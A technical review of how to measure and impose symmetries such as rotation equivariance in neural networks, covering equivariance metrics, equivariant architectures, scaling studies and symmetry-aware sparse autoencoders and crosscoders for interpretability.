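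The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which lets researchers trace the error to particular layers. If a network applies h and then f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · Lh(x)

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of f at h(x). Each layer contributes its own error, and later layers amplify or dampen it.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. Some were CNNs, which designers chose partly because shifting the image shifts the activations. Others were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no comparable symmetry built in. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of equal accuracy, CNNs were no more equivariant than transformers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than CNNs. Larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced the error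 more than architectural changes designed to reduce it.

CNNs lose their expected advantage largely through aliasing. A pixel grid can represent detail only down to a certain fineness, and anything finer appears as a false coarse pattern. For example, a wave with nine cycles, sampled at ten evenly spaced points, has the same values as a wave with one cycle running the other way. Shifting that false pattern amounts to moving the original wave one ninth as far in the wrong direction. Nonlinearities such as ReLU create fine detail, and layers that shrink the grid cannot represent it, so both break the symmetry. Tests that shift images by whole pixels do not detect this.

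The models were also less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for medical images unlike anything in the training data. A good equivariance score on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will be equivariant on microscope slides.

### Measuring equivariance without knowing the map

The Lie derivative requires the researcher to specify ρ, which describes how the output should change. This is easy for a classifier's final scores but hard for a middle layer. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) remove this requirement in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* by measuring how much information the activations on original and transformed inputs share.

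Let Y be a layer's activations on a random input and Y′ its activations on the transformed version. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once you know Y′. Their first measure is the normalized mutual information:

NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

In an equivariant layer, each of the two determines the other, so NMI is 1. A lower value rules out exact equivariance, but a value of 1 doesn't prove it, because any layer that loses no information also scores 1, even if its activations change irregularly.

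Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on all 65,536 possible 4-by-4 images with two pixel values. A Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides, scored 1 for every rotation. A Sobel filter, which detects edges in one direction, scored 0.195 for quarter turns and 1 for the half turn. The half turn only reverses the sign of the Sobel filter's output, but a measure of whether the output rotates like the image would have counted this as a large error.

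Mutual information works poorly for real activations because they almost never repeat exactly. If every input produces different activations, even a random pairing of original and transformed inputs is one-to-one, so it scores as high as the correct pairing. On the raw 4-by-4 images, the correct pairing and a shuffled one both gave the full 16 bits. Schlesinger and colleagues had to group the filters' outputs into coarse categories to obtain their results.

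For real networks they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), an existing measure of similarity between two sets of activations. In its linear form, you subtract the average activation, then compute a table K of inner products between the activations of every pair of inputs. A second table K′ does the same for the transformed inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

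CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

If M is a rotation or reflection of activation space, it preserves all inner products, so the tables are identical and CKA is 1. A lower score rules out exact equivariance with such an M. Like cosines, CKA depends on the choice of coordinates. For a finite group, M is a rotation or reflection in some coordinates, but a trained network may use others. When Schlesinger and colleagues stretched the Laplacian filter's outputs very unevenly, CKA collapsed although no information was lost.

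The new measure corrects some serious errors. The table compares it with a version of LEE on networks that process sets of points in a plane. On both measures, a score of 0 means the network is perfectly equivariant.

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly rotation-equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
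| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The exactly equivariant network scores worst on LEE and the untrained one scores best. The untrained network scores well because its output barely responds to any change in the input, including rotation. LEE was also computed with the wrong ρ for the equivariant network. Another recent measure, from *SEIS* (2026), scores equivariance and invariance separately, but Schlesinger and colleagues found that it misses equivariance when a rotation mixes channels as well as moving them around the image. These problems matter less for Gruver and colleagues' comparison of trained classifiers, whose final scores should stay the same under a small rotation.

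Schlesinger and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on six kinds of task, including image recognition and fluid-flow prediction, with and without randomly rotated examples. On most tasks, the rotated examples made the final layer more equivariant. The exception was adding colour to grey images, probably because that task depends more on texture than on position.

CKA can't distinguish an invariant layer from one that simply copies the image, because both score 1. It also fails to detect aliasing. In one test, keeping only some of the points in a grid of activations raised the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed at about 0.999.

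### When a high score means that little has changed

For a tool that needs an explicit matrix, the most direct test is to fit one and see how well it predicts. Erdogan and Lucic did this for the matrix that their symmetric SAEs use to rotate features. They fitted a single matrix M for the quarter turn and used its powers for the other rotations, minimising

‖φ(gᵖx) − Mᵖφ(x)‖² for p = 1, 2, 3, 4

They started from the identity matrix, which corresponds to perfect invariance, and reported R², the share of variance in the transformed activations that the prediction accounts for. They also reported R² for the identity matrix itself, which predicts the transformed activations by copying the original ones.

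The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. If copying gives a score of R²₀ and the fitted matrix gives R², the matrix explains (R² − R²₀)/(1 − R²₀) of the variance that copying leaves unexplained. For the galaxy model, this is (0.942 − 0.908)/(1 − 0.908), or about 37%.

| Model | R², copying | R², fitted matrix | Share of remaining variance removed | Variance still unexplained |
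|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% | 0.7% |
| Fully connected network, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% | 1.9% |
| Galaxy model | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% | 5.8% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% | 11.7% |

Erdogan and Lucic conclude that linear maps explain most of the effect of rotation. This is well supported for the first two networks. Both learned to compress and reconstruct images, so their activations had to encode orientation, and rotation changed them a lot. The vision transformer's score of 0.981 is almost as high, but copying already gives 0.950, so most of its score reflects activations that rotation hardly changed.

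A matrix can improve substantially on copying without having captured a rotation. Suppose that 95% of the variance lies in coordinates that rotation leaves unchanged, and 5% in coordinates whose new values are unrelated to the old ones. Copying the second group produces an error of twice its variance, so R² is 0.90. A matrix that sets the group to zero halves the error and scores 0.95, but contains no information about rotation. If the changing coordinates instead form rotating pairs, setting them to zero removes about 62% of copying's error over the three turns, because copying's error is especially large on half turns. Discarding whatever changes could therefore produce shares like those of the last three models, but not the 99% of the first two. Erdogan and Lucic's loss discourages this, because four applications of M must also reproduce the original activations, and M cannot recover values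 it has set to zero.

The linear assumption fits least well by either measure on the galaxy and blood-cell models, the two trained on real scientific images. They have the most unexplained variance, and the matrix removes the smallest share of the variance that copying leaves unexplained. This is still true when mirror images are included, though the shares become 38% and 42%.

One possible reason is that the map isn't linear. Another is that the layer has discarded information that any map would need. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, shows that a map exists exactly when any two inputs with the same activations still have matching activations after both are transformed. A layer that records only horizontal edges fails this condition for a quarter turn. The turn swaps horizontal and vertical edges, so predicting the new activations requires the vertical edges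 that the layer discarded. The layer could still be perfect for a task that depends only on horizontal edges.

### A procedure for testing a symmetry

These results suggest four steps for testing a finite group such as C4.

1. Score the copying baseline before fitting anything, and report the share of the remaining variance that the fitted map removes. If copying already scores close to 1, the layer is nearly invariant and a rotation matrix has little left to explain. Shuffled pairs show what chance would produce, and an untrained copy of the network shows what comes from the architecture and the data. On one of Sun's measures of how orderly the activations are as hue changes, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868.

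2. Fit the map on some inputs and score it on others, keeping all rotated versions of an image on the same side of the split. The held-out inputs should resemble those that the tool will later explain, because equivariance weakens on unfamiliar data. It also helps to pass the predicted activations through the rest of the network. Sun found that a random rotation of activation space can beat a correctly fitted map on a geometric score while destroying the network's later behaviour.

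3. Test each layer separately. In AlexNet, linear maps corrected quarter turns less well in deeper layers, and in all four networks that Sun tested, transformations became harder to reproduce with depth. A score for the final output says little about the layer where a researcher plans to train an SAE.

4. Check that repeated application returns to the start. For C4, M²φ(x) should match the activations on the image after a half turn, and M⁴φ(x) should match φ(x). A matrix that shrinks some direction to 0.8 of its length on each turn leaves only 41% of it after four, so it fails even if its prediction for a single turn looks good. The identity matrix passes the M⁴ check trivially, which is why the copying baseline is still necessary. If M⁴ is the identity, the eigenvalues of M show what rotation does to each part of the activations: 1 for directions that stay the same, −1 for those that change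 sign, and the pair ±i for planes that turn by 90 degrees.

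## Deciding how strictly to impose a symmetry, from the record of equivariant networks

Once researchers have measured how well a model respects a symmetry, they have to decide whether to impose it on their tool exactly, only encourage it, or leave it out. Interpretability researchers have little experience with this choice. Researchers in geometric deep learning, the field that builds symmetries into neural networks themselves, have much more, and they have measured the benefits and drawbacks of strictness.

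### How an equivariant layer ties its weights

A convolutional layer shares its filters across positions, and a group-equivariant layer also shares them across other transformations. For C4, the group of 90-degree rotations, the first layer learns a single filter and slides it over the image in four orientations, producing one map for each. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates each map and moves it to the next orientation's place.

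The second layer takes in four maps and produces four more. Without tying, it would need 16 filters, or 144 weights if each filter is 3 by 3. In an equivariant layer, the angle between the input and output orientations determines which filter to use, and the output orientation determines how far to rotate it. The layer therefore learns only four filters, with 36 weights, and generates the other twelve by rotation. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, give the general rule:

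K(gy) = ρ_out(g) K(y) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

Here K(y) is the matrix of weights at position y in the filter, and the two group representations describe how the transformation g rearranges the layer's outputs and inputs. If the network's output should be invariant, the last layer can average over all positions and orientations.

A layer can't hold a copy of its filters for every possible rotation in three dimensions. Designers instead store features as irreducible representations: single numbers that rotation leaves alone, vectors that turn with the input, and higher-order tensors that change in more complicated ways. An ordinary ReLU applied to these vectors breaks the symmetry. In an example from Lippmann and Hamprecht's *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), rotating the vector (1, 1) by a half turn and then applying a ReLU gives (0, 0), but applying the ReLU first gives (−1, −1). These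 networks therefore need special nonlinearities and special ways of multiplying features, which run slowly on current hardware and can make training difficult.

Strictness can also limit what a network of a given size can compute. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) shows that this can happen when every layer must be equivariant. It also shows that making the network larger by a factor of the group's size can compensate when the target is invariant and the data are symmetric.

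Designers can avoid special layers by running an ordinary network on every rotated version of an input and averaging the results, which multiplies the computation by the size of the group. Another method, canonicalization, first rotates each input to a standard pose, but a small change to the input can change that pose abruptly. For example, if an almost perfectly round object has one tiny dent, smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere barely changes the object but can turn the standard pose by a large angle.

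### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A built-in symmetry may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, therefore classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g separately. Let f be the true function that the network should learn, and let p(x) be how common the input x is. For any x that occurs in the data, there are three possibilities:

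| Type | Condition | Example: a half turn of a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | gx also occurs, and f(gx) = g f(x) | 0 and 8 keep their labels |
| Incorrect | gx also occurs, but f(gx) ≠ g f(x) | 6 becomes 9 |
| Extrinsic | gx never occurs | an upside-down 4 is not in the data |

An incorrect symmetry puts a floor under the error. An invariant classifier has to give every member of an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most common true label in that orbit. It gets all the other members wrong. Adding these up over all orbits gives the bound:

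error ≥ Σ over orbits of [ min over labels y of Σ p(z) for those z in the orbit with f(z) ≠ y ]

Suppose that sixes and nines each make up 10% of a set of digits, and that rotating any six by 180 degrees gives an equally common nine. A classifier that is invariant to this rotation must give both digits in each pair the same label, so it mislabels at least half of them, or 10% of all digits, however large it is and however long it trains. If each six were three times as common as its matching nine, and the two still made up 20% of the set, the classifier could label them all "6" and be wrong on only 5% of all digits.

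Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary CNN with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Under the bound, the invariant network could reach at most 90% accuracy on printed digits, but it scored 92.5%. The CNN scored 96.6%. The invariant network got only 63% of sixes and 76% of nines right. Wang and colleagues suggest it beat the bound because a rotated 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6 in some fonts. In those fonts the symmetry is extrinsic, so the bound doesn't apply. On handwritten digits the invariant network did better on sixes and nines, but its accuracy on twos was 91.8%, against 98.6% for the CNN, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

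Imposing the wrong symmetry can be worse than imposing none. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested whether a constraint helps simply by reducing a network's freedom, even if the symmetry is wrong. The data were points in a ring whose labels alternate with the angle, so that the pattern has exactly n-fold symmetry. Adly compared three networks with 1,185 weights each. One averaged its output over the correct n rotations, another averaged over n rotations at the wrong spacing, and the third was unconstrained. The network with the wrong spacing did worse than the unconstrained one, and each doubling of n multiplied the data it needed, relative to the unconstrained network, by about 1.7. Theory predicts that the correct symmetry should halve the relative requirement with each doubling. Adly's estimate was close to this, but too uncertain to confirm that the requirement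 fell at all. The study is small and exploratory, and Adly is most confident in the result for the wrong symmetry.

Extrinsic symmetries can help or hurt. Wang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures, with eight possible answers. When the camera looked from an angle, rotating the image no longer matched rotating the ducks. Image rotation was then extrinsic, meaning that it produced pictures unlike any in the data. Networks invariant to image rotations still beat ordinary CNNs, especially with little training data. When the researchers instead reversed the label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, the same invariance became incorrect. The networks could still learn to recognize no turn and a half turn, which are unchanged by the reversal, but could get the other six answers right only half the time. The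 results matched the expected ceiling of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

The later paper gives a case where an extrinsic symmetry does serious harm. A robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right in a workspace whose two sides had different shades of grey. Mirroring the scene gave the left side shades that occurred only on the right, so the symmetry was extrinsic. A network with mirror symmetry built in couldn't directly use the simplest cue, the difference between left and right, and had to learn the shades instead. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary CNN. Wang and colleagues leave open the general question of when an extrinsic symmetry helps.

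Extrinsic or nearly extrinsic cases are probably common, since many datasets contain objects mainly in certain orientations. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strong asymmetry in every benchmark dataset it examined, but training on transformed copies clearly hurt test performance on only one of them, ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes.

### Evidence at scale

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests whether building in a correct symmetry still helps when data and computing power are plentiful. It compares an ordinary transformer with a similar one that has built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. The task was to predict how rigid objects move and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes. Training used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With equal compute, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss.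 Both models' losses fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant model and 0.268 for the ordinary one. These estimates are statistically compatible, so the advantage stayed roughly constant over the range tested.

The equivariant model's lead was much larger with little data, but training the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the data closed that gap. Brehmer and colleagues studied only one task. They also counted idealised operations, and models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

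Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that symmetry changed the exponent too. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The last column gives the loss that remains after a tenfold increase in compute, according to the fitted exponents.

| Network | Geometric features | Compute exponent | Loss after 10× compute |
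|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | unconstrained | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 40% |

If these trends continue, the gap between the ordinary network and eSEN will grow as compute increases. But the networks differ in more than their symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only invariant features and still scales better than EGNN, perhaps because each of its messages draws on four atoms at once. Better evidence comes from a comparison within eSEN, where raising the highest order of its tensors from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. The ordinary network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple message-passing design because standard transformers became unstable at larger sizes.

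Some of the most successful recent models don't have rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, lacks the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote its developers as saying that the architecture didn't need equivariance and was simpler without it.

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case with PET, a transformer that learns rotations from randomly rotated examples. PET was trained to predict several properties of molecules, including how electric charge is distributed and how molecules respond to electric fields. It matched or beat the released reference models and ran faster. One version fitted 14 times as many atoms on a single processor as NequIP-L, an equivariant model for electron density.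 NequIP-L learned from a less favourable version of the density data, so part of PET's accuracy advantage comes from the choice of target.

PET does especially well on properties that change in complicated ways under rotation. An equivariant network needs high-order tensors to represent these exactly, and the computation needed to multiply such tensors in the standard way grows with the sixth power of their order. Designers therefore usually stop at order 4 or below and build higher orders from products of lower ones. Abbott and colleagues showed that this can fail in gold crystals, where the atoms around each atom form an almost symmetric arrangement. The low-order features nearly vanish there, so their products carry little information. An equivariant network limited in this way could fit one crystal structure, but on new structures its high-order predictions were often no better than always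 predicting zero. PET and equivariant networks with a full set of tensors did not have this limit, though the equivariant networks were slower.

PET's symmetry is only approximate. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a PET model for energies and forces, the median ratio of equivariance error to total prediction error was 10% for energies and 31% for forces. For most of the properties Abbott and colleagues studied, the remaining asymmetry had little practical effect. Among the molecules whose infrared or Raman spectra PET predicted badly, averaging the predictions over 24 orientations made a clear difference for only one. The errors came mostly from chemistry that was rare in the training data. Asymmetry mattered more for electron density, where it contributed substantially to the error in the high-order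 components.

The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared losses at equal training compute, while Abbott and colleagues mainly weighed accuracy against speed and memory use after training. The type of network also matters. The ordinary model that scaled as well as its equivariant counterpart was a transformer, as is PET, while the one that scaled worse was a simple message-passing network. Built-in symmetry looks best when training compute is the main constraint, the features can be complete and the predictions must respect the symmetry exactly. Ordinary networks do better when data are plentiful, speed matters and an exact treatment would need computationally demanding high-order features. Lippmann and Hamprecht conclude that blanket rules for or against building in symmetry are unhelpful.

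### Soft constraints

Designers can also encourage a symmetry without enforcing it. McNeela (2023), in *Almost Equivariance via Lie Algebra Convolutions*, calls a function ε-almost equivariant if f(gx) and g f(x) are always less than ε apart, and surveys several ways of building flexible networks. One of them, the residual pathway, adds two layers together:

f(x) = A(x) + B(x)

Layer A is exactly equivariant and B is unrestricted. Training penalises large weights in B more heavily than large weights in A, so the network uses B mainly for what A can't explain. Other designs relax the weight-tying itself. Relaxed group convolutions mix several tied filters in proportions that may vary between orientations, and partially equivariant networks learn the range of transformations to which they are equivariant. A digit classifier of that kind could tolerate small rotations and still distinguish a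 6 from a 9.

Some layers may need to follow a symmetry more strictly than others. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026), each layer is a weighted sum of an equivariant part and unconstrained parts, and the weights are learned in training. A bound keeps the weights on the unconstrained parts small when the data are close to symmetric, so the designer doesn't have to choose each layer's strictness by hand.

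A penalty term in the training loss discourages asymmetric predictions without changing the architecture. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added one to their ordinary network, penalizing its error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much compute per example. The network's data efficiency improved slightly, but its compute exponent did not change.

Augmentation is simpler still, since it only adds transformed copies to the training data. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's tests with 1% of the data, it prevented overfitting and restored the ordinary network's usual exponent of about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. This fits Brehmer and colleagues' finding that augmentation makes up for scarce data, but the equivariant model still does better at equal compute. Adly reports that augmentation exactly matched an equivariant network when the augmented network also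 averaged over rotations at test time. This is expected, because the equivariant network already averaged its outputs over the same rotations in training, which made the two procedures identical.

### Matching the world and matching the model

In the molecular and physical tasks, nobody doubted the symmetry itself, so the disagreement was about whether imposing it was worth the drawbacks. Designers of equivariant networks can justify a symmetry by pointing to the physics or to the meaning of the labels, because the network has to match the world. An interpretability tool has to match a model instead, and that model may have learned the symmetry partly, wrongly or not at all. To apply the definitions of Wang and colleagues to such a tool, we replace their true function f with φ, which maps an input to the model's activations.

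A symmetry can therefore be right for the task but wrong for the tool. If a blood-cell classifier uses different features for rotated photographs, a tool that forces those features into a single rotating family describes how the classifier should work rather than how it does. Conversely, half-turn invariance is wrong for reading digits but right for a tool that studies the final layer of the invariant digit classifier above, because that network treats a 6 the same when it is rotated by a half turn. A faithful explanation should show this mistake.

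Extrinsic symmetries also mean something different for interpretability tools. An input that never occurs may have no correct label, but a model produces activations for any input. A researcher can therefore run the model on rotated images and check whether the symmetry is correct or incorrect there. If the tool is given only ordinary images, the constraint remains extrinsic and those images can't reveal a mismatch.

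Models often learn symmetries unevenly. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify 3D shapes from limited numbers of transformed copies. The transformers learned invariance to shifts and changes of scale most easily, and needed more copies to learn invariance to rotations. They did less well when shapes were shifted and rotated together, and worst with transformations that distort angles. A tool that assumes the full group of shifts and rotations could therefore be wrong for a model that handles each well on its own.

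A symmetric output doesn't imply simple symmetric features inside the network either. Abbott and colleagues found that PET's last hidden features contain many more types of irreducible representation than its predictions need, and the final linear layer filters out the rest. A tool that allowed only invariant features because the model predicts an invariant energy would miss the non-invariant ones. The mix of types also changes during training. In the model Domina and colleagues studied, almost everything was invariant for about the first 20 passes through the data, even in outputs that should have been vectors. The vector part of the force predictions then appeared suddenly, so a prior that suits one saved version of a model may be wrong for an earlier one.

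### Choosing the strictness of a tool

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for squared error, which is the error that most SAEs minimise. It applies to a tool that must describe a rotated input by rotating its description of the original. If the group representation ρ preserves lengths, the smallest possible error is

error ≥ Σ over orbits of p(orbit) × Var[ρ(g)⁻¹ φ(gx)]

You take the activations for every rotated version of an input and undo the rotation in each. If the model is exactly equivariant, the results are identical. Otherwise, their variance is error that no strictly equivariant tool can remove.

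Suppose a network has edge detectors for light at the top, left and bottom, but the fourth detector is missing, so its output is always 0. Each of the other three gives 5 for its own edge and 0 for the rest. If the four edges are equally common, undoing the rotations gives (5, 0, 0, 0) three times and (0, 0, 0, 0) once. The single vector that fits these best is their average, (3.75, 0, 0, 0). An equivariant tool therefore reports four detectors of strength 3.75, including the one that doesn't exist. Its average squared error is 4.69, a quarter of the activations' average squared length of 18.75. An invariant tool would do worse, with an error of three quarters of that length.

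A residual pathway can represent this network exactly. In matrix form, the strengths of the four detectors split into an equivariant part and a remainder:

diag(1, 1, 1, 0) = 0.75 I + diag(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75)

The large negative entry in the remainder shows which detector is missing. The unrestricted part B can represent anything that A can, so the split between them depends partly on the penalties. Before interpreting B as a violation of the symmetry, the researcher should average it over the group and move that average into A.

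Some of the arguments about data and compute apply only weakly to interpretability. Researchers can generate new activations by running the model, so saving data matters less than it does when each example needs a laboratory measurement, though examples of a rare concept may still be scarce. Most tools are also small compared with the models they describe, so the extra compute a soft constraint needs is easier to accept.

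An exact constraint is safe when the symmetry holds by construction, as in a reparameterization or an equivariant layer. A soft constraint is the better default for a learned symmetry, because the fitted model can then deviate from the symmetry where the data do.

Soft constraints can still hide a real asymmetry if it affects few inputs. If edges with light on the right are rare, ignoring the missing detector adds little reconstruction error, so a strong penalty will shrink the residual towards zero and the tool will again report a fourth detector that doesn't exist. Refitting the tool with weaker penalties, and once with none, shows how much its results depend on the strength of the penalty.

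## Building a symmetry group into a sparse autoencoder

A dictionary can respect a symmetry exactly if it learns one feature and generates the others by transforming it. Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen (2023), in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding*, built a model of this kind for images. Sparse coding is an older relative of the SAE that also describes its input as a sum of a few dictionary elements. Their model starts from a single element d and adds a transformed copy, L_g d, for every transformation g in the group:

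image = Σ a(g) L_g d + noise

Each strength a(g) belongs to one transformation g. If a transformation h moves the whole picture, the strength at g moves to hg and keeps its value. Shewmake and colleagues proved that this still holds when overlapping elements compete to explain the same part of a picture. The overlap between two copies of an element depends only on their relative transformation, just as the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors depend only on their relative orientation. The experiment only illustrates the proof, because its dictionary consisted of shifted copies of a striped patch that the researchers chose, and the test images came from the model's own formula.

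An SAE can't simply copy this design. Rotating a picture is a known operation on pixels, but its effect on a network's activations isn't known in advance and may only roughly follow the group. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found an example in transformers that predict which way the surfaces of a 3D shape face. The predicted directions should rotate with the shape, and after training on rotated examples they mostly did. On test shapes, the activations inside the attention heads also rotated approximately as they should, but the weights did not have the exact symmetry that would guarantee this for every input. A dictionary with an exact constraint would therefore assume a stricter symmetry than the network showed, since the network was only nearly equivariant, and only on data like its training data.

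Two methods learn from data how the activations change when the input is transformed. Group crosscoders store a separate direction for each transformation, while equivariant SAEs store one direction and a matrix that transforms it.

### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from a single set of latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed it to follow features through the layers of a language model. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used transformed versions of the same image in place of layers. Writing φ(x) for the activations on image x, the encoder, decoder and loss are

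f = ReLU(W_enc φ(x) + b_enc)

φ̂(gx) = W_g f + b_g, for every g in the group

L = Σ ‖φ(gx) − φ̂(gx)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first sum in the loss runs over the transformations. The encoder receives only the original image, but the decoder has to predict the activations on every transformed version, using a separate block of weights W_g for each. The vector dᵢ concatenates feature i's directions from all the blocks.

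For the four edge detectors, a group crosscoder for C4 could learn features like these:

| Feature | Original | Quarter turn | Half turn | Three-quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the top | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Light at the left | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The cosine between the two rows is 0, so an ordinary comparison finds no relation between them. But if you move the blocks of the first row one place to the left, and the first block to the end, you get the second row. Gorton therefore measures the similarity of two features as the largest cosine over all such rearrangements:

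S_ij = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

Here g reorders the blocks without changing the numbers inside them. The two edge features now have a similarity of 1, which identifies them as rotated copies of each other.

The blocks can take any values, so a group crosscoder can also show where a family is incomplete. If the network had no detector for light at the right, the last block of the first row would be (0, 0, 0, 0).

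Gorton trained a group crosscoder on mixed3b, one of InceptionV1's early layers, using 32 transformations (16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their reflections). Gorton sampled ten positions from each photograph, favouring those with strong activations and avoiding the corners, which rotation would cut off. Gorton then tracked each position to its new location in the transformed images, so that all 32 blocks represent the same part of the picture.

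Gorton used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items close together in two dimensions, to see which features belong together. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had sorted by hand. Some clusters were also ordered internally, such as one for divots and corners that ran from angular shapes to curved ones. Features from an ordinary SAE on the same layer formed less distinct clusters. Comparing the blocks within a single feature showed its symmetry. The blocks of a curve feature matched only after a 360-degree turn, while those of a line feature also matched after 180 degrees.

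The evidence is qualitative. It consists of two maps and a comparison of three features, with no score for how well the clusters match the known families. The maps also differ in more than the training method. Gorton measured similarity between crosscoder features with the maximum over the group but used the plain cosine for the SAE, which treats rotated copies as unrelated. Some of the neater clustering may therefore come from the measure. Gorton had earlier tried a method that would have separated the two effects. It recorded how each feature of an ordinary SAE responds to every transformed image and compared those responses up to rotation. This took a lot of compute, and Gorton published no results from it. The contrast between curves and lines is more convincing because it agrees with what Olah and colleagues had found by inspecting neurons.

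The choice of penalty affects how clearly a gap in a family shows up. Lindsey and colleagues penalise the sum of the lengths of a feature's blocks, while Gorton penalises the length of the whole vector dᵢ. A feature with 32 blocks of length 1 is penalised 32 times as much as a feature with one such block under the first method, but only √32, or about 5.7, times as much under the second. Gorton's method therefore adds a smaller penalty for describing a pattern and all its transformed versions with one feature. But it barely pushes blocks that are already short towards zero, so a block that should be zero may keep a little noise. Lindsey and colleagues recommend using the length of the whole vector only when researchers don't need to find features specific to one layer. By analogy, the sum would be better for finding missing copies.

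The method also doesn't shorten the dictionary. The four edge orientations still take up four entries, and each entry is now four times as long. The number of blocks needed for a family with one member per transformation is therefore the square of the group's size, or 1,024 for Gorton's group.

### Storing each concept once

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this growth by changing the linear representation hypothesis itself. In the usual version, a concept has one fixed direction. In theirs, it has one direction for a chosen standard version of the input, called the canonical version, and a matrix M supplies the others. If x is the canonical version, dᵢ the direction of concept i and αᵢ its strength, then

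φ(x) ≈ Σ αᵢ dᵢ

φ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖ Σ αᵢ dᵢ = Σ αᵢ (Mᵖ dᵢ)

where g is a quarter turn and p the number of quarter turns. All concepts share the same M. A researcher can see how a feature behaves under rotation by comparing dᵢ with Mdᵢ: if they are the same, the feature is invariant. For a group that also contains reflections, a second matrix R plays the same part for mirror images.

The tool consists of an SAE and the matrices. Suppose the canonical version of an edge has the light at the top, with activations (5, 0, 0, 0), and the SAE receives a picture of the edge after a half turn.

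1. The network's activations are (0, 0, 5, 0). The encoder turns them into a latent for "edge" with the value 5. It should give the same latent for all four orientations.
2. The decoder multiplies the latent by the stored direction (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives the canonical activations (5, 0, 0, 0).
3. The matrix M shifts every number one place to the right. Applying it twice gives (0, 0, 5, 0), the activations at the start.

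The basic training loss asks the SAE to reconstruct every rotated version as the canonical one:

‖φ(x) − D(E(φ(gᵖx)))‖²

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. Two other versions encourage invariance through a weighted penalty, on differences between the latents in one case and between the outputs in the other. Erdogan and Lucic train M separately, with the loss for fitting a matrix to rotated activations described earlier. Neither the SAE nor the matrix affects the other's training, so a researcher can train them in either order and even on different data. This also means that nothing in training minimises the error of the final result, after both have done their work.

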